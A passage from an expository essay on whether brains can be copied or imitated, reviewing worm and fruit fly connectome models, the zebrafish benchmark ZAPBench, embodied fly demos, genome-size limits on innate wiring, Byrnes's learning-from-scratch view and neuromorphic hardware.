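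They then asked whether anatomy could have predicted these responses. They built a model of the same network, with connection strengths from synapse counts, signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and common assumptions about timing. They stimulated each model neuron in turn and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using the standard score

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

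where *y* is a measured response, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the average of all the measurements. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0. It did contain some information, since pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one, but it was useless for predicting how large.

One possible reason is that synapse counts predict connection strength poorly. So Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection in the diagram, without adding any. The match improved but was still poor, which suggests that some signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. In 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release, the responses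 matched the anatomy somewhat better.

A clear example of the problem is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. The anatomical model predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, often within seconds, and they expect there are more.

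The low score is limited evidence for several reasons. The worms were immobilised and came from a sickly strain that crawls at about a fifth of normal speed. Responses varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign, so no fixed model could have predicted them all. The anatomical model's timing assumptions may also be wrong, although the RID result doesn't depend on them. Drifting peptides may matter more in a worm than in a large brain, where they have much further to travel. The worm may be harder to copy than one would expect from its 302 neurons.

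Randi and colleagues predicted which neurons would be active together in an undisturbed worm more accurately from the measured responses than from either the raw synapse counts or the anatomical model. In 2023, Gal Haspel and colleagues argued for systematically perturbing the worm's neurons until researchers know how each one's output depends on its inputs. Fitted models of parts of the worm already exist. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), the simulated neurons that control crawling settle, without any input, into a state that favours moving forward.

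### The fruit fly's feeding and grooming circuits

The best evidence for the copying argument comes from a model with almost no biological detail. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult female fly and made every one of them an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The first equation below is the usual one for such a unit, and the second makes its input fade after each incoming spike:

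$$T_m \frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \tau \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the voltage of neuron *i*, *g<sub>i</sub>* is its current input, and the time constants *T<sub>m</sub>* and *τ* are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When another neuron *j* fires, *g<sub>i</sub>* jumps, after a short delay, by

$$w_{ji} = \pm\, n_{ji} \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

where *n<sub>ji</sub>* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*. The sign comes from software that guesses each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. Because the input fades much faster than the voltage can follow it, a single jump raises the voltage by at most 16% of its size, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

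Every number except 0.275 came from earlier work on flies. Shiu and colleagues chose that one so that a strong signal from the fly's sugar sensors would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model's response to sugar is therefore no evidence by itself, since they tuned the model to produce it. But tuning one constant could not have produced it from just any wiring. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 networks. (This comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because the constant was chosen for it.)

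The more important tests concern things the constant was not tuned for. Shiu and colleagues switched on each of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, first in the model and then, using light, in living flies, and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted in the fly | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct in 101 of 106 cases, or 95%. But most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen. A smaller test of the response to water had a more even mix of outcomes. The model predicted that six neurons were necessary, and silencing five of them in flies did weaken the response. It predicted that five others were unnecessary,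 and was correct about four.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. In the model, taste neurons carrying a receptor called Ir94e suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low salt. Experiments on flies confirmed both the suppression and the exception. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch sensors in the antenna connect directly to the same neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Only the first group activated that neuron in the model, despite the similar counts, apparently because the second group also excites neurons that inhibit it. Recordings from flies showed the same difference. This is good evidence for copying, since the model reproduced an effect of the whole network that nobody had programmed in.

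Most of the failures have identifiable causes. The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one at rest does nothing. The model therefore got the role of a neuron type called Phantom wrong, which in a real fly probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron that is active at rest. A second type, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off, which suggests the same kind of hidden signalling as in the worm.

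The model also depends much more on the assumption that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits than on the tuned constant. Changing the constant by 30% in either direction left accuracy at 85% or more. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit in flies, and when Shiu and colleagues assumed instead that it always excites, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and false alarms in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%. The connectome would have been much less useful without reliable information about which connections excite and which inhibit.

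The fly and worm results conflict less than they seem to. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would fire, or fire more, along strong pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, and they warn that their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Randi and colleagues tested predictions of the size of every response across the worm's whole head. When the question was only which responses would be large, the worm's anatomy also had some predictive power.

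### Motion vision and trained parameters

Some computations depend on details that a wiring diagram doesn't contain. To detect motion, a circuit has to compare light at one point with light that fell on a neighbouring point a moment earlier, so the time each neuron takes to respond matters. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used training to set the unknown response times and connection strengths.

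Their model covers 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The fly's eye is a regular grid, so they assumed that the same small circuit repeats across it and that cells of one type are identical. This left 734 unknown numbers: a response time and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each kind of connection. Without the connectome, they would have had more than a million unknown numbers. They played film clips to the model's light sensors and trained the unknown numbers by backpropagation so that a second network could read off how each part of the image was moving. The second network received the neurons' activity only at a single instant, so it could not detect motion by itself.

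The team trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points, using only the wiring and the task, with no recordings of neural activity. They then compared the versions, mainly the ten that did the task best, with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Each visual neuron responds more strongly either to light getting brighter or to light getting dimmer. Biologists know the preference for 32 of the cell types, and the typical prediction across the versions was right for all of them. The model also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of motion and that the cells that feed them are not.

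To find out how much the training had contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues kept the same wiring but gave the unknown parameters random values. These untrained networks still accurately predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light, but they predicted direction poorly. Trained networks also made poor predictions when they included only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells. The fly's preference for light or dark therefore follows largely from wiring and signs, while its sense of direction needs both the wiring and the right parameters.

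To do the training, the team had to know what this part of the brain does, which is detect motion. That was easy because biologists have studied fly vision for decades, but nobody could write down the corresponding task for most circuits in the human cortex.

### Why many parameter sets fit the same recordings

The 50 trained versions had different parameters even though they had the same wiring and did the task about equally well. Modellers call such parameters unidentifiable, meaning that the available data do not determine a single set of values. Models fitted to recordings of brain activity have the same problem.

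Suppose a neuron's response *r* depends on two inputs:

$$r = a x_1 + b x_2$$

If the two input neurons always fire together, then *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x* and the response is (*a* + *b*)*x*, so we can learn only the sum of the two strengths from the recordings. The model fits perfectly with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, but also with *a* = 3 and *b* = –1. The two versions give different responses only when the inputs differ. If an experimenter silences the first neuron, the response is *x* in the first version and –*x* in the second. Recording the undisturbed brain for longer would not help, because the inputs would still fire together.

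The same thing happens on a larger scale. A neuron with 100 possible inputs has 100 unknown connection strengths. If those inputs show only 10 independent patterns of activity, the recordings supply 10 equations, which leaves 90 strengths or combinations of strengths undetermined. If a connectome shows that only 8 of the 100 candidates connect to the neuron, 10 patterns can be enough. Lappalainen and colleagues likewise found that their method is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains.

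Real recordings are less informative than this example. Calcium imaging, the method that covers the most neurons, typically takes between 1 and 30 pictures a second, too few to catch individual spikes in many cells. Unrecorded neurons can also mislead a modeller. If one of them drives two others, those two will be active together, and the modeller may conclude that one drives the other. Researchers can avoid this error by stimulating neurons at times they choose, so that no unrecorded neuron can be responsible for the timing. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes combining such experiments with the connectome to estimate the fly's "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences each other neuron. It also suggests where to begin, because in a simple model built from the fly's wiring, activity falls into small groups of neurons, and the groups hardly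 affect each other.

Unidentifiable parameters don't always matter for copying. If two sets of values produced the same behaviour in every situation, either would do for human-level AI. But two models can agree on everything in the recordings and still differ on an unfamiliar problem. Lappalainen and colleagues use their 50 versions to estimate this risk, and they trust a prediction about an unrecorded cell more when the versions agree.

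### The zebrafish and ZAPBench

The larval zebrafish is the best animal for collecting wiring and activity together. It is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, and microscopes can record about 80% of its brain at once, compared with about half of the worm's nervous system. Schons describes the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench), which Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025. It contains recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a fish performing several behavioural tasks. Competing programs receive a stretch of past activity and must forecast what follows. The first entries included standard forecasting methods, which treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers, and models that directly predict the next frames of the three-dimensional video recording.

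A high score on ZAPBench, as with any forecast of recorded activity, is weak evidence that a program copies the brain. The benchmark will become more useful for the copying argument when researchers finish tracing the wiring, which they were still doing in 2025. They could then give one forecaster the true connectome and another a shuffled one, and see whether the true wiring improves the forecasts. This would measure how much the wiring determines about ordinary brain activity, without researchers having to choose a few interesting circuits first.

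Zebrafish models of behaviour are still narrow. Liu and colleagues built SimZFish, which combines a simple network with a virtual eye and a mechanical body. It reproduces one reflex, swimming along with a moving background, and a robot version swims in real water. Zanichelli and colleagues also mention early models, based on partial wiring, that correctly predict how neurons in the fish's brain hold its eyes in position.

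### A virtual fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and begins to eat. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined existing parts: the brain model of Shiu and colleagues, the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a physically simulated fly body with 87 joints. Philip Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering.

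The program alternates between running the brain model and moving the virtual body, each for 15 milliseconds of simulated time. When the body touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the model. After each run of the model, it reads a few output neurons, including two for steering, one for forward speed, one for grooming and MN9 for feeding. Their activity goes to separate controllers, which move the legs. The body's new position then determines the next sensory input.

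Very little of the walking comes from the connectome. Eon slightly modified leg controllers from NeuroMechFly that had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The program uses a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The team set by hand how strongly a given neuron's activity affects, for example, the speed of a turn. The visual model feeds signals into the brain, but Eon calls them "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does. The company compares its method to predicting a car's motion from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it leaves open whether the copied brain could control the legs itself.

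Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, says that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon has not published enough detail to show whether its model does better. Shiu partly agrees. He says "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and prefers to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's post also says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover the fly's full range of behaviour.

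Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, made the critics' point with a deliberately absurd experiment. They connected the worm's connectome to a fly's body, randomly linking 148 sensors on the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate artificial network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs, with the movements of real flies as its target. The result walked realistically, although worms have no legs and the model does not explain how either animal moves. The worm's wiring stayed fixed, so all the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

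A simulated fly can walk realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly whose controller learned to walk and fly from recordings of real flies. The walking in Eon's video is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right. The digital sphinx doesn't discredit the feeding and grooming, though, because the brain model controls when those behaviours start, and Shiu and colleagues tested the relevant circuits against living flies before anyone attached a body. The video adds a working loop between brain and body, but it doesn't test the wiring further.

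### The male connectome and the video games

Eon needed substitutes partly because a brain without a nerve cord cannot move legs. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other partners. The connectome has more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections (Leong 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Because it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, modellers can follow a signal from the eye or the antenna through the brain to the neurons that drive the leg muscles.

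Within days, programmers posted videos of the fly's brain "playing" *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In the *Doom* version, according to the software engineer Alex Wormuth, quoted in Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons in the model, and a program converts the resulting activity into key presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a training signal.

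Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind these demonstrations and concluded that most of those available do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the *Beat Saber* version said that it was trained too heavily on one song, cannot play others and makes little use of what it sees. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in two other kinds of demonstration. In the first, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, which could learn the game by itself, as in the digital sphinx. In the second, they used backpropagation to change the connection strengths inside the connectome, so the network was no longer the fly's.

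The programmers could shuffle the fly's wiring, retrain the added layers and compare the scores. If the shuffled network plays just as well, the fly's particular wiring contributes nothing to its performance. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who commented on the digital sphinx for The Transmitter, recommends this kind of control for all such models. Shiu and colleagues ran one on the sugar circuit, which makes their result stronger evidence than a video of a fly playing *Doom*.

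### What the models leave out

A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry. The brain model responds the same way every time because it has no hunger, hormones or neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). It treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells. Adding the missing chemistry is difficult because animals use hundreds of these chemical signals and, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, biologists have sensors for only a small fraction of them. Even a perfect wiring diagram would not show which signals are present at a given moment.

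The fly model also has no plasticity, so it cannot learn to avoid a smell that preceded a shock, as a real fly can. Stimulating dopamine neurons, as in the *Doom* demonstration, does not solve this by itself. In an animal, dopamine can change synapse strength, but the connectome contains no rule for how much or under what conditions, so a programmer has to supply one.

A scan that also showed which receptors and ion channels each neuron has would help with both problems, by narrowing down the neuron's unknown parameters and indicating which neuromodulators affect it. As of October 2025, Schons knew of no connectome with these molecular labels. The most promising method is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, while coloured markers attached to particular proteins stay in place.

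### What came from wiring and what needed fitting

The behaviours in these studies differ widely in how much the connectome contributed.

| Behaviour or response | What the wiring contributed | What people fitted or added |
|---|---|---|
| Fly feeding and antennal grooming | Which neurons take part and how different tastes interact | One constant, and a choice of which sensory neurons to activate |
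| Fly visual cells' preference for brighter or dimmer light | Nearly everything, given the signs | Almost nothing |
| Fly detection of the direction of motion | Necessary but not sufficient | 734 parameters, trained on a motion task |
| Virtual fly's leg movements | Nothing | Controllers trained on real flies |
| Video games | Little or nothing in most demonstrations | Trained layers or retrained connections |
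| Worm neurons' responses to stimulation | A weak tendency | Direct measurement |

The feeding model is a small but real case of copying without understanding. Its builders had no theory of how a fly combines tastes, yet they learned something new about Ir94e from the network. But they relied heavily on details established by decades of experiments, such as which neurons sense sugar, what MN9 does and how glutamate usually acts. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this combination of detailed knowledge and no general theory. Where such details were missing, as in motion vision, Lappalainen and colleagues used knowledge of what the circuit is for instead, so their success supports a weaker claim than the one a human copy would need.

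All the clear successes concern short pathways that are much the same in every fly. Mineault points out that in flies the wiring drives function, whereas in the mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning. A person's knowledge of a language probably depends on the exact strengths of a great many synapses, and setting every synapse to 0.275 millivolts would erase most of it. To test whether a copy can preserve anything learned, researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain and see whether a model built from the map avoids the smell too. None of the models described here has passed such a test.

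## Scaling a brain-like learner instead of copying one brain

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a shortage of data severely limits emulation. Builders of a brain-like learner avoid most of this shortage because the learner does not have to preserve anything a brain has learned, but it has to acquire language, skills and knowledge for itself. How hard that is depends on how much of human intelligence is present at birth.

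### Bostrom's case for learning from the bottom up

Bostrom argued in 1998 that, given fast enough hardware, a brain-like network needs the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He considered the input the easy part because the necessary sensors already existed.

Among learning rules, Bostrom preferred Hebbian learning, in which a connection gets stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together:

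$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

Here *x* is the activity of the sending neuron, *y* that of the receiving neuron, Δ*w* the change in the strength of the connection, and *η* a small constant that sets the learning rate. A synapse can follow this rule using only what happens at that synapse, without anyone supplying the right answer. Bostrom doubted that Hebbian learning alone could explain how people store structured knowledge. He expected the brain to combine it with learning from reward, and perhaps with rules not yet discovered, but he thought there might be as few as two or three rules in all.

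Bostrom worried more about architecture. Genes give a newborn's brain some structure, and if every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, researchers would have to work out those circuits one by one. He thought this unlikely, mainly because the neocortex is so uniform and flexible. Its layers, cells and local connections look much the same in areas with different functions, and even in different species. In 1988, experimenters reported rerouting visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound, where neurons then became sensitive to visual features. People blind since early in life use their visual cortex to read Braille. When the cortex is damaged early in life, even extensively, other areas can often take over the lost functions.

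His last argument is that humans surpassed the other apes over a fairly brief period, so natural selection had little time to build detailed content into the new parts of the cortex. A few simple changes are a more plausible explanation. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes one. Over about six million years, the cortex in the human line doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more, making extra copies of the same units.

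These findings are good evidence that genes do not assign a fixed job to each patch of cortex, but much weaker evidence that the cortical circuit itself is simple. The ferrets' rerouted cortex still had its own cells and its own way of learning, which the builders of a brain-like learner would have to reproduce. Some older parts of the brain also have no substitute. For example, people who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts or remember new events.

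Bostrom himself raised the objection that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but no human-level language or abstract thought. He cites an experiment in which a dolphin learned to work a mechanism that released fish on both sides of a net. The experimenters then moved that dolphin to the other side and put a second dolphin next to the mechanism. The second dolphin took as long to learn, on average, as the first had, although the first could have told it what to do. The result shows only that the dolphins failed to pass on one useful fact, but a large cortex is clearly not enough. Bostrom suggests that the missing ingredient may be small, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If he is right, somebody who scaled up a cortex-like network without knowing about that ingredient might still not get human-level language or abstract thought.

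Bostrom estimated, as "a wild guess", that neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's architecture and learning rules within fifteen years, by about 2012, but they still have not. Oliver Rhodes, who works on brain-inspired computers, says in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that so much about the brain remains unknown that using it as a blueprint is far from trivial.

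### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome limits how much structure can be inborn. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates what it would take to list every connection in a human brain. Somebody would have to name a target for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and picking one neuron out of 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits:

$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

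The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At 2 bits each, that is 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or less than a gigabyte. Even if the genome described nothing but the brain, it would be about 600,000 times too small to specify every synapse. A roundworm's genome has room to specify each of the worm's 7,000 or so synapses, but the human genome can contain only rules for wiring, such as which kinds of cell connect and how a module repeats.

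The whole inborn design of a human brain would fit on a memory stick, which is good news for anyone who wants to build a brain-like learner. Much can still be innate, and Zador argues that most animal behaviour is. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. In Zador's view, evolution did most of the learning by testing quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and the genome passes on the results as rules for wiring the brain. A child then learns quickly because its brain already suits what it has to learn.

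*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) used artificial networks to test whether a short set of rules can carry a specific skill. The researchers trained a large network, with about 600,000 connection strengths, to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, stood in for the genome. It received the labels of two neurons and calculated how strong the connection between them should be. In each round of training, the large network practised the task, the small one learned to approximate the resulting connections, and this approximation became the large network's starting point for the next round. In the end, the small network could generate a large one that was 94% correct before any practice. Guessing would score 10%, and an ordinary network reached about 98% after full training.

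So a genome can encode a particular ability even when it is hundreds of times smaller than the wiring, and the small size of the human genome does not prove that people are born with few abilities. However, the compression in this test was 322-fold, far less than the brain's 600,000-fold.

Another of their results supports Bostrom. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs, a compressed network started out 76% correct, but from there it improved no faster than a network that had begun with random connections and reached the same level by practice. The inborn wiring gave it only a head start. That can decide whether an animal survives its first week, but a machine in a laboratory can start without any skills as long as training it doesn't take too long. Recognising digits and sorting photographs are easy tasks, though, and nobody has shown that a brain-like learner could pick up language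 or reasoning from a random start.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain in a way that is compatible with both Bostrom's and Zador's views. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume produces more or less random outputs at first and becomes useful only through experience. He calls this part, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth and contains the instincts that evolution has encoded in the genome.

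When a brain learns from scratch in this sense, its genes still supply its learning rules, its large-scale plan of connections, and settings such as how fast each area learns, but not the content it learns.

Mice show why an animal needs both parts. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape may be a diving bird. The genome cannot attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will represent such a shape. The brainstem therefore has its own crude detector, connected directly to the circuit for running away. According to Byrnes, the Steering Subsystem also sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem, and these are the main reason similar cortices learn human things in humans and squirrel things in squirrels.

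Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from wiring that appears to be random. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals before passing them on. Byrnes thinks each granule cell receives a random selection of nearby signals, partly because a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify all the connections. In fruit flies, the comparable cells connect differently in genetically identical individuals. If the mixing is random, the neurons that receive the mixed signals cannot have an inborn use for them and have to learn one.

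Counts of cell types support the same conclusion. Chen and Macosko review recent atlases that sort the neurons of the whole mouse brain by their gene activity. The greatest variety is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions. The cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types in enormous numbers, although one neuroscientist had estimated that the cortex, as the seat of higher thought, might contain as many as 1,000 types. One would expect this distribution if the cortex runs a general learning method while every instinct needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires precisely timed commands to dozens of muscles. The evidence is indirect, because the same few cell types could in principle form many different inborn circuits.

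Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker reject this picture and think the cortex contains inborn modules for particular abilities. Experiments on newborns haven't settled the matter because they are hard to interpret. Zador points out that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. Byrnes attributes this early preference to the brainstem. Infants also start learning early, and by three months they have been awake for some 4 million seconds. Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists share his view, since few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

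If Byrnes is right, the builders of a brain-like learner need only the learning method and a few instincts. In *Two subsystems*, he suggests that these must include curiosity, at least early in training, because a system that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. Curiosity alone might leave a network studying the shapes of clouds forever, so it probably also needs an innate interest in human speech and activity. It does not need hunger or a fear of spiders. He argues that it does not need ordinary social instincts either, because some people who lack them are clearly intelligent, although a machine without them would raise obvious safety concerns.

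This adds substance to Bostrom's answer about dolphins, whose brainstems may steer a large cortex towards other things. But Byrnes admits that he doesn't know all the necessary drives, and the list could be long. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that evolution built many specialised cost functions (measures of error that learning reduces), and that each may train a different part of the cortex.

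### Why a learner needs more theory than a copy

Someone who copies an adult brain can copy its skills without knowing how the brain acquired them. The fly model that predicted feeding, for example, had fixed connections and no learning rule. An emulated adult with faulty plasticity might still talk and reason for a while, but a brain-like learner with faulty plasticity would never learn to do either, because it acquires all its abilities through its learning rule.

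Researchers can't simply record that rule. They can measure how one synapse changes when two neurons fire close together, but they also need to know how a synapse finds out whether the brain as a whole is doing well. Suppose a child mispronounces a word. A great many synapses took part, and only some of them ought to change. A purely Hebbian synapse registers only that the neurons on both sides were active, so it would strengthen the mistake. A "three-factor" rule adds a reward signal *r*:

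$$\Delta w = \eta\, r\, x\, y$$

When *r* is negative, the connections that produced the mistake get weaker. But if the whole network receives the same *r*, all the other active connections get weaker too, including useful ones. The network can average out these errors only over many attempts, and the larger it is, the more attempts it needs.

Backpropagation avoids the problem by passing errors backwards through the network, but this calculation uses the strength of every forward connection. Neurons have no known way to read the strengths of other neurons' synapses. According to Byrnes, researchers have proposed a huge number of ways brains might do something equivalent. Neuroscientists have not agreed on any of them.

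The builders of a learner therefore need to know not only how single synapses work but also what goal the brain's learning serves, which signals guide it and where those signals go. That knowledge amounts to a theory of learning, even if it falls well short of a theory of intelligence.

Byrnes argues that the theory may be manageable. A learning method can be far simpler than what it learns, as in deep learning, where a short program produces a very complex network. People invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors dealt with, so human learning probably relies more on general principles than on many special tricks. Builders could take complicated details, such as the layout of the cortex's 180 or so areas, from published anatomy. They could also leave out some parts of the brain, since some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum, which normally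 contains more than half of the brain's neurons.

A brain-like learner would still be harder to debug than an emulation. A team that copies a brain can compare each simulated neuron with a living one. If a brain-like learner still could not talk after a long childhood, the fault might lie in the learning rule, the architecture, the drives or the experience, and examining any single part would not reveal which.

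### How neuromorphic hardware works

A conventional computer keeps its data in memory chips and moves them to a processor for every calculation. Neuromorphic hardware saves energy mostly by avoiding these transfers and by running processors only when needed. As Rhodes explains to Scallan, a brain has no separate memory area. Its connections store information where they use it, and designers of neuromorphic chips likewise put memory next to the circuits that need it. The chips are also event-driven, so a processor can sleep until a spike arrives.

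Computing only when a spike arrives can greatly reduce the number of operations, because real neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 incoming connections, and each of the sending neurons fires once a second. A program that processes every connection once a millisecond performs a million operations a second, nearly all on inputs that are zero. An event-driven chip performs about a thousand.

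Designers build such chips in two main ways. In digital designs, small processors calculate each neuron's voltage step by step. In analog designs, a physical circuit stands in for each neuron. A capacitor that charges from its inputs and leaks through a resistor obeys the same equation as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so its voltage can represent the neuron's without being calculated. The BrainScaleS-2 system at Heidelberg University uses analog neurons that run faster than biological ones, and a digital processor beside them can change the connections according to whatever learning rule the user programs.

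### What the largest machines hold

Hala Point, which Intel announced in April 2024, packs 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a box the size of a microwave oven. It can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. The neurons are spread over 140,544 small cores, with about 8,000 on each. A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons. The gap in synapses is wider, nearly 800 times even by the low estimate for the brain, because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron. Intel has likened the machine's power to that of an owl's brain, but heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* reports that some experts find such comparisons misleading.

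Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories use Hala Point to explore large-scale brain-based computing. Intel promotes the system mainly for conventional deep learning on live video, speech and wireless signals. The telecoms company Ericsson has used Loihi 2 chips to look for savings in its networks.

SpiNNaker2 is the successor to a machine at the University of Manchester. Each chip has about 150 low-power processors that run neuron models as ordinary software, so researchers can swap in a new model or learning rule. According to Vogginger's *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025), the installation at TU Dresden will be able to simulate up to 5 billion neurons in real time. That is more than five times as many as the Manchester machine, according to TU Dresden (2025). Sandia National Laboratories also has a SpiNNaker2 system,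 which is meant for exploring uses in nuclear deterrence, according to its *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025).

The company that sells SpiNNaker2 has since moved further from brain modelling. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has changed its name from SpiNNcloud to Sparxity and installed a system with 656,640 cores on about 4,300 chips at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Sparxity advertises faster solutions to certain equations and lower energy use in machine learning, and it is expanding into AI inference, which means running models that are already trained.

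China's largest machine of this kind is Darwin Monkey, from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World’s Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, says it simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. Intel, TU Dresden and the Chinese developers have each called their machine the world's largest. In July 2026 another Chinese team announced a smaller project aimed at speed, a chip that stores data and computes in a single memory array to model brain structures in real time. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, identifies the GPU in that comparison as Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020.

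The neuron counts measure capacity, not what a network of that size would learn. None of the announced uses involves a network that starts like a newborn and acquires general abilities, and the human-sized simulations researchers have run on ordinary supercomputers don't learn. Better chips would make a brain-like learner cheaper to run once somebody knew which learning rule to use. But they can also make that rule harder to find because, as Rhodes notes, keeping memory close to computation restricts which algorithms a chip can use.

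### The comparison with deep learning

Deep learning is the best evidence that people can build a capable mind-like system without a theory of intelligence. Its engineers know the architecture and the learning rule exactly, because they wrote both. They know much less about the resulting network, which has billions of trained connection strengths. Byrnes grants that researchers may be able to decipher any one item in such a network with enough time, but the network contains millions of them, and some may be impossible to explain. Engineers made these systems more capable by enlarging them and training them on more data, without first explaining how they worked.

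A brain-like learner could succeed in the same way. Its builders would need a good learning rule and a lot of computing power, but they might understand the finished mind no better than people now understand language models.

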